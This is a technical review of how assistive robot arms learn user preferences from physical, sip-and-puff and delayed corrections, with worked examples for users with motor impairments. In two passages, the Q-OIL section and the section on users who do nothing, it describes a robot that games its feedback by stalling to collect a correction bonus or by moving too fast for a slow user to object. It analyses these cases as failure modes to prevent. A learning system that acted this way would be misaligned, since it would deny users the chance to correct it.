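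In a simulated grid world, the standard method, which assumed that the user understood the controls, learned the wrong rewards. When Reddy and colleagues gave it the learned beliefs about the controls, it recovered accurate rewards. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than theirs.

In another experiment, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. They played as if gravity were weaker than it was, and their actions best fit a model in which they expected a slower game. The software then replaced each input with the action that would produce the result the player expected. Players landed more often and crashed less, and their agreement with the statement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

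The assistance also lowered the craft's average speed by 30%. A slower speed would make most games easier, so the improvement doesn't prove that the software identified the players' beliefs correctly. The paper reports no motor impairments among the players, and the game is far simpler than controlling a robot arm.

The model also assumes that a person's beliefs stay the same. That suits someone who has practised with an arm and still misjudges its speed, but it doesn't cover mode errors. To interpret a sip the man gives in the wrong mode, the robot would have to track which mode he thinks is active, and that belief can change with every switch.

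### Separating wishes from errors

The six corrections to the left and four to the right fit two users equally well: one who wants right but whose corrections to the right register as left 60% of the time, and one who wants left but whose corrections to the left register as right 40% of the time. Each correction has a 60% chance of registering as left for either user, so collecting more corrections of this kind could not distinguish them.

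Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour, including errors. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. Watching the person in more situations does not help, because the result holds even when the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

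Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot solve this problem by preferring the simplest explanation either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and they find three absurd explanations that are hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. In the first, the person wants nothing and would act the same way whatever the reward. In the second, the person wants every action they take, so the man wanted every weak sip. In the third, the person wants the opposite of everything they do and always chooses the worst action. A sensible explanation, in which the man wants the cup at 15 cm and his breath sometimes fails, takes longer to write down. This argument is less firm than the first because program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann call their results here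 semi-formal.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions that cannot come from observation. Prompted trials let the observer assume that people are trying to follow the prompts on the screen. Twenty prompts to go left would produce about 18 lefts from the first user and 12 from the second, which is usually enough to tell them apart. Jain's training task and the known tasks of Reddy and colleagues serve the same purpose. Reddy and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis to support their own finding that estimating beliefs and rewards together works badly.

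Prompted trials don't contradict the theorem, because they add information from outside the user's ordinary behaviour. They assume that people try to follow a simple instruction, which is hard to dispute, although errors in a test can differ from those in daily use. But prompts can't show how a person weighs effort, because someone told to puff will do so even if they wouldn't have bothered just to move a cup. A robot could therefore have all of the man's error rates and still be unable to determine whether he left the cup at 5 cm because he liked it there or because moving it was too much work.

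## Deciding when a correction should not change the robot

Even a robot that models a user's errors well can learn the wrong preference if the user cares about something its features leave out. Suppose the arm carries the woman's tea at a slant, and she twists the gripper to level the cup. The robot's only feature is the cup's height above the table. Her twist also lowers the cup slightly, so with the usual update for pushes, the robot learns that she likes the cup low. It should let her level the cup without learning anything about height.

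*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the test in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* for corrections that the robot's features cannot explain well. It estimates a separate β for each correction, which here measures how well the features explain the correction rather than how reliable the person is. When β is low, the robot makes a smaller update.

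### Effort that the known features cannot explain

The method assumes that a person decides how much to change the features and then looks for an easy way to do it. The robot calculates u*, the smallest input that would have changed its features by the same amount, and compares it with the person's actual input, u_H. The 2023 follow-up, *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes u* as the correction the person would have made if only the feature in question had bothered them.

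Every input in this comparison has the same effect on the features, so the feature weights cancel out of the Boltzmann-rational formula and only effort remains. After an approximation, the logarithm of the correction's probability is, up to a constant,

−βλ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) · log β

where λ is the weight of effort and k is the number of dimensions of the input. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the estimate:

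β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Suppose the woman applies 5 units of effort to a seven-jointed arm (k = 7), with λ = 1. If she pushes the cup straight down, 4.9 units would have lowered it just as far, so β̂ is 3.5. If she uses the 5 units to level the cup and it sinks slightly, 1 unit would have lowered it as far, so β̂ is only 0.15.

The robot converts β̂ into q, the probability that its features explain the correction, and scales the usual update by it:

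θ_new = θ_old + α · q · ΔΦ

If levelling the cup lowers the height feature by 0.05 and α is 2, the usual update reduces the height weight by 0.1. With q = 0.1, the weight falls by only 0.01. In the full method, q also depends on the new weights and the size of the feature change, so the software solves the equation numerically.

### Four tasks with a cup

To find out which values of β̂ indicate a missing feature, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a robot arm to change one named feature, such as the cup's angle or its distance from the table. They then recalculated β̂ for the same pushes with that feature either included in the robot's list or left out. β̂ was significantly higher when the feature was included (p = 0.0017). When it was left out, the pushes still noticeably changed the features the robot did know, which is how a robot that learns from every push learns false preferences.

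Another 12 people aged 18 to 30, ten with technical backgrounds, then corrected a robot as it learned. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. In one task of each pair, the robot lacked the feature that participants had to correct. Each person tried both the new rule and the usual one.

| | Robot lacked the feature | Robot had the feature |
|---|---|---|
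| Regret | lower with the new rule (p = 0.001) | no significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Total movement of the weights | less with the new rule (p = 0.0025) | no significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

The filter kept the robot from learning the wrong things without measurably hindering correct learning, though 12 people are too few to rule out a small loss. Participants also reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), on a scale that included having to undo their own corrections. They didn't think the robot understood them better or did the task better, which makes sense because a robot that avoids learning something false about height still hasn't learned to level the cup. The paper reports no motor impairments among the participants, and the researchers chose the motions they had to teach.

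The test fails when a known feature happens to change along with the missing one. In a separate study of whole demonstrations, 12 people had to keep a cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. From one starting position, some of them also kept the cup away from a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were trying to avoid the laptop.

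The opposite error occurred when participants had to keep the cup close to the table. They lowered it gradually, but the ideal motion under the robot's formula was to lower it immediately. A single demonstration therefore left the robot uncertain about the objective, even though it had the right feature. All 12 demonstrations together identified the objective.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot working close to someone could ignore a correction it cannot explain and carry on with its task. Not learning from the correction makes sense, but the robot should still follow it. If a woman levels a tilted cup and the arm then returns to its old plan, the cup tilts again when she lets go, so she has to hold it level all the way to the table. The robot could instead keep the new angle until the task ends and store nothing.

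The robot could also try to learn the feature it is missing. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) and *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), when β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot learns a new feature from the person before it updates the weights. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot names the feature it is unsure about and then requests new demonstrations. These methods can make an unexplained correction useful, but they need more input from a user who may have little effort to spare.

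### Reshaping the update

Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, point out that Bobu and colleagues' filter may learn nothing at all from a very noisy person. Their own method adjusts the update instead of shrinking it:

θ_new = θ_old + α · (g + ĝ)

Here g is the usual update, and ĝ is the output of a neural network, which the designers prevent from exceeding g in size. They train the network in advance on simulated people whose preferences are known and whose inputs contain errors. Training aims to make as many of those inputs as possible satisfy

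‖α(g + ĝ)‖² − 2e · α(g + ĝ) < 0

where e is the gap between the true weights and the robot's current estimate. The condition means that the update must bring the estimate closer to the truth. If the true weight is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.2, any increase below 0.6 does so. An increase of 0.7 overshoots to 0.9, which is farther away than before.

The designer has to specify which preferences are likely and how people's inputs tend to go wrong. If the designer expects people either to want the cup well away from a pitcher or not to care how close it gets, the network shifts its interpretation of an ambiguous push towards one of those two preferences.

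In simulations with 100 artificial users of a robot arm, StROL had lower regret than the usual update, Bobu and colleagues' filter, and the rule that updates one feature at a time. It kept its advantage as the inputs became noisier, but lost it when the users' preferences differed from those the designer had specified.

Twelve people from the Virginia Tech community, with an average age of 23.5, then taught a real arm to carry a cup in three tasks. They spent significantly less time correcting the robot with StROL than with the one-feature rule or the filter, and regret was lower. Some participants gave up after a few corrections with the two older methods. The robot started over after every trial, so the study did not test lasting updates. The paper reports no motor impairments among the participants.

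Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that if ĝ is too large, people can't teach preferences the designer did not expect. This could be a problem for someone whose neck brace requires the cup to approach from an unusual side. If the designer's list of likely preferences came from people without impairments, StROL would pull the user's corrections towards what those people want.

### Judging a correction by its result

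Recent research suggests that a policy that copies every intervention can perform worse than one that learns from none. *ROVE* (2026) reports that even skilled operators of a humanoid robot hesitated or pulled their hands back just after taking over. A standard method that imitates interventions often learned this hesitation too, and it did worse on both test tasks than a policy trained only on the original demonstrations.

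ROVE divides each intervention into a period of adjustment and a period of recovery. It applies a penalty of 1 point for every ordinary time step and 500 for the end of the adjustment period, so the software learns to assign low values to the actions before that point. It then trains the policy to favour actions that make finishing the task more likely. Over three rounds of training, the success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster.

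*Q-OIL* (2026) finds that real users' corrections are imperfect and can diverge from the policy the robot is learning. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trial and reward, so the robot can benefit from corrections without poor ones limiting its final performance. *FlowDAgger* (2026) mixes corrections with records of the robot's own successful runs during training to preserve behaviour that already works.

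A filter based on task success works well for corrections that rescue a failing task, but poorly for corrections that express a preference. The robot completes the task whether it stops the cup 5 cm or 15 cm from the man's face. A reward like ROVE's would even penalize his correction if it made the delivery take longer.

### Slips, emergencies and misread plans

A user may also give a command by accident. The entropy test for sip-and-puff commands checks for such accidents, but nobody in those studies has used it to choose which commands the robot learns from. When users correct the robot by pushing it, the robot must also rule out forces they did not apply, such as those from the cup catching on the edge of the table. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) lists this as a practical difficulty of force sensing and recommends combining force data with information about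 contacts and objects.

Other corrections are deliberate but respond to a passing circumstance, such as tea that is too hot. A temperature sensor could detect hot tea, but the most general evidence is whether the user repeats the correction. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to a lasting preference and a passing one. A correction has a 90% chance of recurring the next day if the preference is lasting and a 20% chance if it is passing. One repeat raises the probability of a lasting preference to 82%, and two raise it to 95%. The robot could therefore keep the cup at 15 cm for today and store that distance only after a repeat, although the man would have to make an extra correction.

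*When, Where, and What to Correct* describes software that learns to recognise the moments before people intervene and applies the learned correction only at similar moments. While the robot practised, the correction was active for 8.5% of the time in a marker-insertion task and 21.3% in a cup-stacking task. However, the marker version recognised only 17 of 36 new moments at which people began to correct the robot. The software would also treat hot and cold tea alike unless a sensor could distinguish them. Mehta and colleagues simulated people whose preferences change midway through a task, but a robot that adapts quickly to a real change of mind would also adapt quickly to a correction made only because one cup was hot.

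An emergency stop gives the robot little information about the user's preferences. Suppose a child reaches for the cup and a user halts the arm. The Boltzmann-rational model treats this as a choice between continuing and stopping. The robot can infer that continuing was worse, but the reason could have nothing to do with the cup's distance from the user's face. A separate stop command would identify these cases, as would the user restarting the same motion once the child has gone.

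Neither Bobu and colleagues nor Mehta and colleagues included emergency stops in their tasks. A user who takes over to prevent an accident may still give the robot useful evidence that its earlier actions were going wrong. But as Wang and Fitzgerald note, the user's next actions may be only an acceptable recovery.

Finally, the user may have misread the robot's plan. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people from a university community supervised an arm as it placed shapes in coloured holes. One version of the robot would have succeeded on its own in 75% of trials and the other in 25%. With the more competent robot, participants corrected 9.8% of the motions that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% with the less competent one. A robot that improves may therefore receive more unnecessary corrections.

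These corrections did not mislead the robot about the task, because people still steered the shape towards the correct hole. A needless correction to a path is more likely to mislead. If the arm was about to swing away from the woman's face and she pushed it away just before it did, the usual update would raise the distance weight even though the plan already suited her. The robot could check for this by comparing her correction with the rest of its plan. If the plan would soon have had the same effect, she probably misread the plan.

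Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, try to prevent misreadings by making the arm's movements show which goal the robot has inferred. In their user studies, people understood significantly better what the robot had inferred and spent less effort controlling it. Wang and colleagues found that such movements did not significantly affect how accurately people judged whether a correction was necessary, but with only ten people per condition, they could have missed a modest effect.

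### When tremor looks like a missing feature

Bobu and colleagues' filter measures wasted effort, and tremor wastes effort too. In the example, suppose a tremor adds force at right angles to the intended input without changing the cup's height. The estimates then become:

| User | β̂ when she pushes the cup down (feature known) | β̂ when she levels it (feature missing) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3.5 | 0.15 |
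| Mild tremor (3 units) | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Strong tremor (10 units) | 0.035 | 0.028 |
| Steady, with a quarter of the strength | 57 | 2.3 |

A robot calibrated on steady users would discount almost every correction from a user with tremor, including those that its features explain. If it assigned each correction a q of 0.1, she would need about ten pushes to teach it what a steady user could teach with one, even though she is less able to make repeated pushes.

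Weakness causes the opposite error, where the robot learns from a push it should ignore. When a weak user tries to level the cup, her push has a β̂ of 2.3. That is close to the 3.5 for a steady user's push that the robot's features can explain, so the robot would accept the weak user's push and learn the wrong thing. But her pushes change the features less, so the robot would learn only a little from each one.

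A sip-and-puff user could run into either problem. Suppose the line from his face to the cup lies at 45 degrees to the axis he can control. He moves the cup 10 cm along that axis, but moving it about 7 cm directly away from his face would have taken it just as far from him. A robot that assumes he could have made the shorter movement will treat half of his squared effort as unexplained.

If the robot correctly limits its comparison to one axis, no easier input exists, and the difference in the formula falls to zero. Every sip then looks fully explained, even if he moved the cup only because it blocked the television. His choice of control mode might provide better evidence. If he switches modes when the current one could have moved the cup just as far from his face, he probably wants something besides distance.

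Calibrating the filter to each user would solve part of the problem, because it can remove a bias against noisy users. The robot could ask a user to make several corrections for known reasons, then learn which values of β̂ are normal for that person. With the mild tremor, an explained correction still has a β̂ 3.3 times as high as an unexplained one, so a personal threshold could often tell the two apart. With the strong tremor, the ratio is only 1.2, and ordinary variation between pushes would probably hide the difference even after calibration.

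Neither group tested personal calibration. Bobu and colleagues combined data from their 12 calibration participants and acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the person. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the robot could estimate how good a teacher each person is and adjust the updates more for poor teachers. Their results offer some indirect support for this idea, because StROL outperformed the older methods when it had an accurate model of people's errors, even with no information about their likely preferences. Jain did fit a personal β for people with motor impairments, but only to infer the goal of the task in progress.

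### The price of each mistake

A robot that cannot be sure why someone corrected it has to weigh two costs. If it misses a valid lesson, the user must make the correction again. If it learns a false one, the user must undo it or live with the result. Let M be the cost of a missed update, W the cost of a wrong one, and q the probability that the lesson is right. Learning is then the better choice when

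q > W / (W + M)

| Situation | W compared with M | Confidence needed to learn |
|---|---|---|
| One command undoes the update | a quarter | 20% |
| Undoing takes as much effort as repeating the correction | equal | 50% |
| Undoing takes three times as much effort | three times | 75% |
| The user cannot undo it, and it spoils the next 20 deliveries | 20 times | 95% |

If every sip becomes twice as tiring, the effort of undoing an update and the effort of repeating a correction both double, so the threshold in this formula stays the same. A user's limited energy is therefore a reason for caution only when undoing an update is harder than repeating a correction. That is often true for people with limited movement, such as the user who can push the arm away but not pull it back. A wrongly learned height preference can also affect many tasks before the user works out the cause. If updates were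 easy to undo, the robot could learn from less certain corrections.

The experiments give only partial estimates of these costs. ROVE's comparison shows that unfiltered learning can leave a robot performing worse than no learning, and StROL's participants spent less time on corrections when the robot handled their errors better. But Bobu and colleagues did not report how much effort their filter saved, and the participants in both their study and Mehta and colleagues' could push the arm freely. The balance between W and M could be quite different for someone who needs several breaths to reach the right control mode.

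The harm from rejecting a correction also depends on how the robot records it. Wang and colleagues argue that failing to make a necessary correction harms learning more than making an unnecessary one, because the robot may take the user's silence as approval of a failure. A filter can create the same problem if it deletes a correction and the remaining record makes the delivery look acceptable. When the woman levels the cup and the robot cannot explain why, it should mark that delivery as unresolved so that it does not later count the slanted cup as one she accepted.

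## What the timing of a correction shows

The timing of a correction is also evidence of what the user wants. If a user does nothing while the robot moves a cup across the table and acts only as it nears his face, the robot might infer that he objects to the last part of the motion and accepts the rest. Both inferences assume that he can act as soon as he objects. Most studies of timing involve people who can act almost that quickly, but a sip-and-puff user may need several seconds.

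### Eight people supervising a robot

*Q-OIL* looks most closely at when people step in. Eight people who were familiar with controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, in 24 runs totaling about 200,000 time steps. Participants took over with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller that moved the robot's hand in all three directions at once and worked the gripper. The researchers left out rotation so that people could respond in time. The paper reports no motor impairments among the participants.

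To judge each moment, the researchers trained an expert policy for each task and used it to estimate V*(s), the value of being in state s. The robot earns a reward only when it finishes the task, and each step of delay reduces the value. With a discount of 1% per step, a state has a value of 0.61 when it is 50 steps from success and 0.37 when it is 100 steps away.

Earlier methods often assume that people react to a single bad action. *RLIF* (2023), for example, simulates a supervisor who may take over whenever the robot's action is worse than an expert's by a set margin. The paper acknowledges that real people may behave differently, and it also tests the method with a real user. In the *Q-OIL* data, the robot's action was about as good when people took over as at other times, but the value had levelled off or fallen in the preceding steps. Progress was lower before takeovers than elsewhere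 for every participant and every task.

Reaction time could explain part of this result. If someone needs half a second to respond to one bad action, the robot is already doing something else when they take over, so a comparison at that moment misses the action they were responding to. The value would fall before the takeover whether or not reaction time plays a part.

The corrections themselves were poor. The researchers divided the number of steps to success after a person's action by the number after the best possible action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for full demonstrations. In 30.1% of interventions, the robot ended up farther from success than when the person took over. One likely reason is that corrections start wherever the robot got stuck, while demonstrations start from an ordinary position. Still, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52 to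 70% of cases, depending on the participant.

### Predicting when people step in

The researchers turned the pattern into a simple model of the supervisor:

P(intervene at t) = α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise

Here k is the number of steps over which the person judges progress, and δ is the threshold for poor progress. The person steps in with probability α when progress is poor and β otherwise. The best fit had k = 9, δ = −0.158 and α = 0.6.

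Because the threshold is negative, the value has to fall, not just stop rising. A robot 50 steps from success would have to slip back to about 80 steps away within nine steps, as it might if it dropped the object. The fitted model therefore detects setbacks better than standstills, although the paper describes the pattern as stalled progress.

The researchers tested the model on interventions they had not used to fit it:

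| Model of the supervisor | Predicted interventions that were real | Real interventions that the model predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the observed rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Reacts to a single bad action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Reacts to poor progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The progress model is the best of the three, but more than four in five of its predictions are wrong. It is more useful for simulating many supervisors than for explaining why one person intervened. When the researchers used it to compare six learning methods, the ranking matched the one from tests with four real people.

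The model also measures only progress towards completing the task, so the value rises steadily as the robot brings the cup to within 5 cm of the man's face. Under this model, he would have no reason to intervene at 15 cm, where he wants the cup to stop.

### Rewarding the correction but not the mistake

Since corrections were often poor, *Q-OIL* uses them as hints about what to try. As the robot learns, it receives a small bonus, b, for each step under the person's control. The bonus makes the robot explore similar actions, which it drops if they don't lead to success.

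A simple bonus would backfire, because the value of an action includes the rewards that follow it. A robot that stalls, gets rescued and collects a bonus would learn that stalling pays. The method prevents this by keeping two value estimates:

Q_task(s, a) = r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt(s, a) = r + b + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward, γ is the discount, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The robot uses Q_opt to improve its policy. Q_opt estimates future reward using Q_task, which contains no bonuses, so each bonus counts only at the step where the person acted.

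Suppose the robot can stall and wait for rescue, which leads to an outcome worth 0.50, or keep going, which leads to one worth 0.55. The bonus is 0.1, and the discount is small enough to ignore.

| | Value of stalling | Value of keeping going | What the robot learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate that includes the bonus | 0.60 | 0.55 | stall |
| Two estimates | 0.50 | 0.55 | keep going |

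In simulation, the version with one estimate got worse as the researchers raised the bonus, while the version with two worked about equally well over a fifty-fold range of bonus sizes.

Four people then supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, and *Q-OIL* achieved the highest success rates with the fewest interventions. On a real arm with a single supervisor, it had 10 to 50% higher success rates on three tasks than the other methods and required almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also used it to improve a pretrained policy for a two-armed robot, which then put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 attempts, compared with 0% for the best alternative. The robot poured coffee beans in 70% of ten attempts, compared with 30%.

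Methods that imitate corrections did about as well when simulated supervisors gave perfect ones. The advantage lies in tolerating poor corrections, which should suit people whose devices make corrections clumsy. However, the bonus fades as interventions become rarer, and the task reward takes over. That works for a robot that was stuck, but a task reward doesn't reflect where the man likes the cup to stop. Once he stopped correcting the robot, only a weak imitation term would favour 15 cm. Even if he had stopped because he was tired, the robot would gradually unlearn his preference.

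### Timing as a clue to the goal

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested whether the moment of a push helps a robot work out where a person wants an object to go. They used 3,585 corrections from 120 people in a university community who had supervised an arm as it placed shapes in holes. One model looked at where the person took hold of the arm and which way they first moved it. Another looked at the robot's motion up to that point and estimated, for each possible goal, how likely a correction was at that moment. If the arm is heading straight for the red hole, for example, a push makes little sense for someone who wants the red hole. The combined model gave timing a weight of 0.8:

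P(goal) ∝ P(time | goal)^0.8 · P(place | goal)^0.2

For corrections made in the first 90% of the motion, the model that combined timing and place located the goal more accurately than a model using either one alone. When the researchers included later corrections, the combined model was less accurate than place alone. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very close to the hole. Timing is therefore most useful while the correction is still under way. It could help a sip-and-puff user, whose corrections take a long time to complete, provided the robot has an accurate start time for the correction.

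Wang and Fitzgerald built on this work with 876 of the corrections. Besides ranking the corrected path above the planned one, they paired better and worse moments from before the intervention, assuming that the motion gets steadily worse in the person's eyes until they act:

V(x_t) > V(x_{t+1}) for every step t before the intervention

They also tried assuming that the motion first improves and then gets worse. In the tests used to choose the models' settings, assuming a steady decline gave an average error of 0.94 seconds in predicting the time left before an intervention, compared with 1.11 seconds for the rise and fall. Pairs from after the intervention were worse for this prediction (1.18 seconds) but better for locating the goal. Combining pairs from before and after worked well for both, but not significantly better than the best single source for either.

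Shuffling the order of the learned values made five of the six models worse at predicting interventions, so the history of the motion carries information that its individual moments don't. This agrees with the *Q-OIL* finding, but the two studies of pushes share a dataset, so they aren't independent evidence.

### A correction that arrives 44 cm late

Suppose the man's arm has just gripped the cup and is carrying it across the table at 10 cm per second, low over an open laptop 35 cm wide. He objects when the cup reaches the near edge and wants it higher. The arm is in gripper mode, so he needs three hard puffs to reach the mode for up and down, then a soft puff to raise the cup. He takes 0.8 seconds to react and 1.2 seconds for each mode switch:

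0.8 + 3 × 1.2 = 4.4 seconds, and 4.4 × 10 = 44 cm

The cup is 9 cm past the far edge of the laptop when it rises, so a robot that pairs the soft puff with the current state learns to raise cups over bare table. The robot would also be misled if it assumed that its motion got steadily worse. At ten records per second, the 4.4 seconds after the user's objection contain 44 steps, and the robot would rank each as worse than the one before, even those after the cup had safely passed the laptop.

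TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, partly accounts for the delay in a person's feedback. The person rates a machine's behaviour as it acts, and the machine learns to predict the ratings. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that TAMER describes the delay with a probability curve, inspired by research on how long people take to respond in visual search tasks. The machine divides the credit or blame for each rating among its recent actions, according to how likely the delay between each action and the rating is.

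The delay curve has to fit the user. If the robot is set to assume delays of 0.2 to 1 second, it assigns the blame to the stretch of the cup's path 2 to 10 cm before the correction, nearly all of it past the laptop. If it is set to assume 3.4 to 5.4 seconds, it assigns the blame to a 20 cm stretch centred on the laptop's near edge. This is the right area, but each centimetre gets only 5% of the blame, so the robot needs many corrections to learn exactly where the problem starts. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) describes the delay in TAMER as trivial because people usually need little time to judge a behaviour and send a rating, but this does not hold for a man who needs three mode switches to make a correction.

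A robot with mode switches can record when each switch began, which is better evidence than a fixed curve. The first hard puff came only 0.8 seconds after he objected, when the cup was 8 cm past the near edge. The robot finds the right place if it dates the correction from that puff and subtracts his usual reaction time, which it would have to measure for him and his device. This fails when he changes mode for another reason. It also fails with scrolling modes, because he gives no input while he waits.

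### Learning from late interventions

Finding the right moment is not always enough, because a late correction may no longer show the robot what it should have done. For example, raising a cup once it is over bare table teaches the robot little about how to approach a laptop. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured this effect with a simulated humanoid and a simulated expert. After learning from datasets of equal size, the robot earned an average reward of 4,165 when the expert intervened early, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones.

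Their remedy is to ask the person afterwards how late each intervention was, on a four-level scale from a minor mistake to a crash that had already happened. The software then compares stretches of motion that led to an intervention with stretches that did not. It ranks the corrected stretch as worse only if the person was at least as tolerant then as during the uncorrected one, because a tolerant person steps in only when a lot has gone wrong, whereas a strict person would have stepped in over a small mistake. The software learns which states to avoid from these comparisons.

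In a simulated highway task with human experts, a car trained with Zhu and colleagues' method crashed or broke the rules in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for ordinary imitation of the interventions. A method that treated all driving outside a window before each intervention as good failed in every run. When the delay labels were less accurate, the failure rate of Zhu and colleagues' method rose to 58%. At a simulated intersection, their method did only slightly better than ordinary imitation, failing in 40% of runs compared with 45%.

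Their four levels happen to match the four sip-and-puff commands, so the man could label a correction with one breath after the delivery. But the levels describe how bad things had become before the person acted, and the delays came from inattention or from waiting to see whether the car would recover. The man may object to a minor problem at once but still act late because his interface takes time. A robot would need to record his patience and the interface delay as separate numbers.

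Another approach is to warn the user earlier. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, gave operators a headset that showed the robot's planned motion in the real workspace. While an operator was in control, the software kept recording what the robot would have done and paired each rejected plan with what the operator did from the same position. With five episodes of correction per condition, this method had an average success rate of 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for imitating ordinary corrections. The preview alone did not explain the gain, since when the robot only imitated the corrections, earlier ones raised the success rate on two tasks, lowered it on one and made no difference on another.

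The preview showed 30 actions at 20 per second, which is 1.5 seconds of motion. The man needs 4.4 seconds, so his correction would still arrive 2.9 seconds and 29 cm late. A longer preview would help if the robot could predict its actions that far ahead. A simpler fix is for the arm to pause at the first hard puff, after moving 8 cm, and wait for him to finish switching.

### Quick interfaces and slow ones

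None of these studies tested a device as slow as the one in the example. *CARE* (2026), which studies robot transport guided by a person, simulated operator delays of up to 2 seconds, less than half the man's 4.4 seconds. As the delays increased, they interrupted the interaction before they had much effect on whether the robot finished its task.

Data from slow users might exaggerate the finding that people respond to poor progress. A stalled robot stays stalled long enough for a slow user to reach the right control mode, but a brief jerk is over before the user can act. Most of the recorded corrections would therefore address lasting problems, even if brief ones bothered the user just as much, and a robot trained on them could learn that the user doesn't mind being jolted.

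The nine-step window is unlikely to transfer either. By the time a slow user takes over, the robot may have already recovered before the last nine steps. Researchers could test this by having the same people supervise the same robot, once with a SpaceMouse and once with a sip-and-puff device, and checking whether the two sets of corrections concern the same events.

### When the user does nothing

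Many methods also learn from the moments when nobody intervenes. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models when people step in, so that the robot can learn from both interventions and their absence. This makes good use of scarce data if the person could have intervened. A user with limited motor control may do nothing because they approve, because correcting the robot takes too much effort, or because a slow interface leaves them no time to act.

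Suppose the robot is undecided about whether the man likes its current motion. If he likes it, he never corrects it. If he dislikes it, the chance that he corrects it depends on the situation:

| Situation | Chance of a correction if he dislikes the motion | Belief that he likes it after one delivery without a correction | After ten such deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, with enough time | 80% | 83% | over 99.9% |
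| Tired, with enough time | 20% | 56% | 90% |
| Motion ends before he can act | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The 90% is too high if the same tiredness stops him every evening, because the calculation treats each delivery as a separate chance to object.

People without motor limitations also miss corrections. Wang and colleagues tested 60 supervisors, who missed 11.3% of the motions that needed correcting with a robot that was usually wrong and 2.8% with one that was usually right. They also stepped in earlier with the better robot, which conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' assumption that growing trust makes people slower to intervene. Participants had to be able to stand for up to an hour, which excludes many users of assistive arms.

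Wang and colleagues conclude that the lack of a correction is weaker evidence of approval when the robot is highly competent. They report that 7.1% of the better robot's uncorrected motions were failures, compared with 4.1% of the worse robot's. These figures are inconsistent with the rates of missed corrections. If three quarters of the worse robot's motions would fail and people miss 11.3% of those failures, about 26% of its uncorrected motions should be failures. The same calculation gives about 1% for the better robot, which would make the lack of a correction much stronger evidence of approval when the robot is competent.

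Treating an absence of corrections as the goal is even riskier. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) points out that methods based on avoiding interventions assume the interventions are informative enough to identify the desired behaviour. If the user is slow to respond, the robot could reduce corrections simply by moving faster. A 60 cm delivery at 10 cm per second takes 6 seconds, which gives the user time to correct a problem he notices at the start. At 15 cm per second it takes 4 seconds, which is too short for him to correct anything. The robot would receive fewer corrections and could treat the higher speed as an improvement.

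The robot can identify some of these cases itself. It can measure how long each motion lasted, check which mode was active and estimate how long this user takes to switch, so it can exclude deliveries that he had no time to correct. It can also look for abandoned corrections. Two hard puffs followed by nothing may mean that he started to object and gave up, or that the cup had already passed the laptop. Fatigue is harder to detect, but if he corrects a motion every morning and never in the evening, the robot shouldn't infer that he prefers that motion in the evening.

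## Gaze and brain signals as feedback

Gaze and brain activity might show whether a user who makes no correction is satisfied or just tired. While the user watches the arm, an eye tracker or scalp electrodes could detect disapproval without a sip-and-puff command. But users don't produce most of these signals deliberately, so the signals are harder to interpret than commands.

### Looking and wanting

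A user may look at a cup because he wants a drink or because he is checking that it is upright. *Design and Implementation of a Human-Robot Joint Action Framework using Augmented Reality* (2022) describes a study in which Aronson and colleagues recorded the gaze of people sharing control of a robot and found that planning glances followed different patterns from monitoring glances. Another group predicted people's requests from gaze alone with 76% accuracy, and its robot reached the object 2.5 seconds earlier than one that only reacted to requests. About one in four predictions was wrong, so a second source of evidence helps. *Intent at a Glance* (2026) cites work by Aronson and Admoni that combines gaze with the user's control input to predict the goal.

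The robot's motion also draws the user's gaze. In *I Can See Your Aim* (2018), people used a handheld robot whose tip moved towards whatever they looked at. The movement changed where they looked, which moved the tip again. They performed worse and reported a higher workload than when they worked by hand. They did better than by hand with a version that combined gaze with knowledge of the task.

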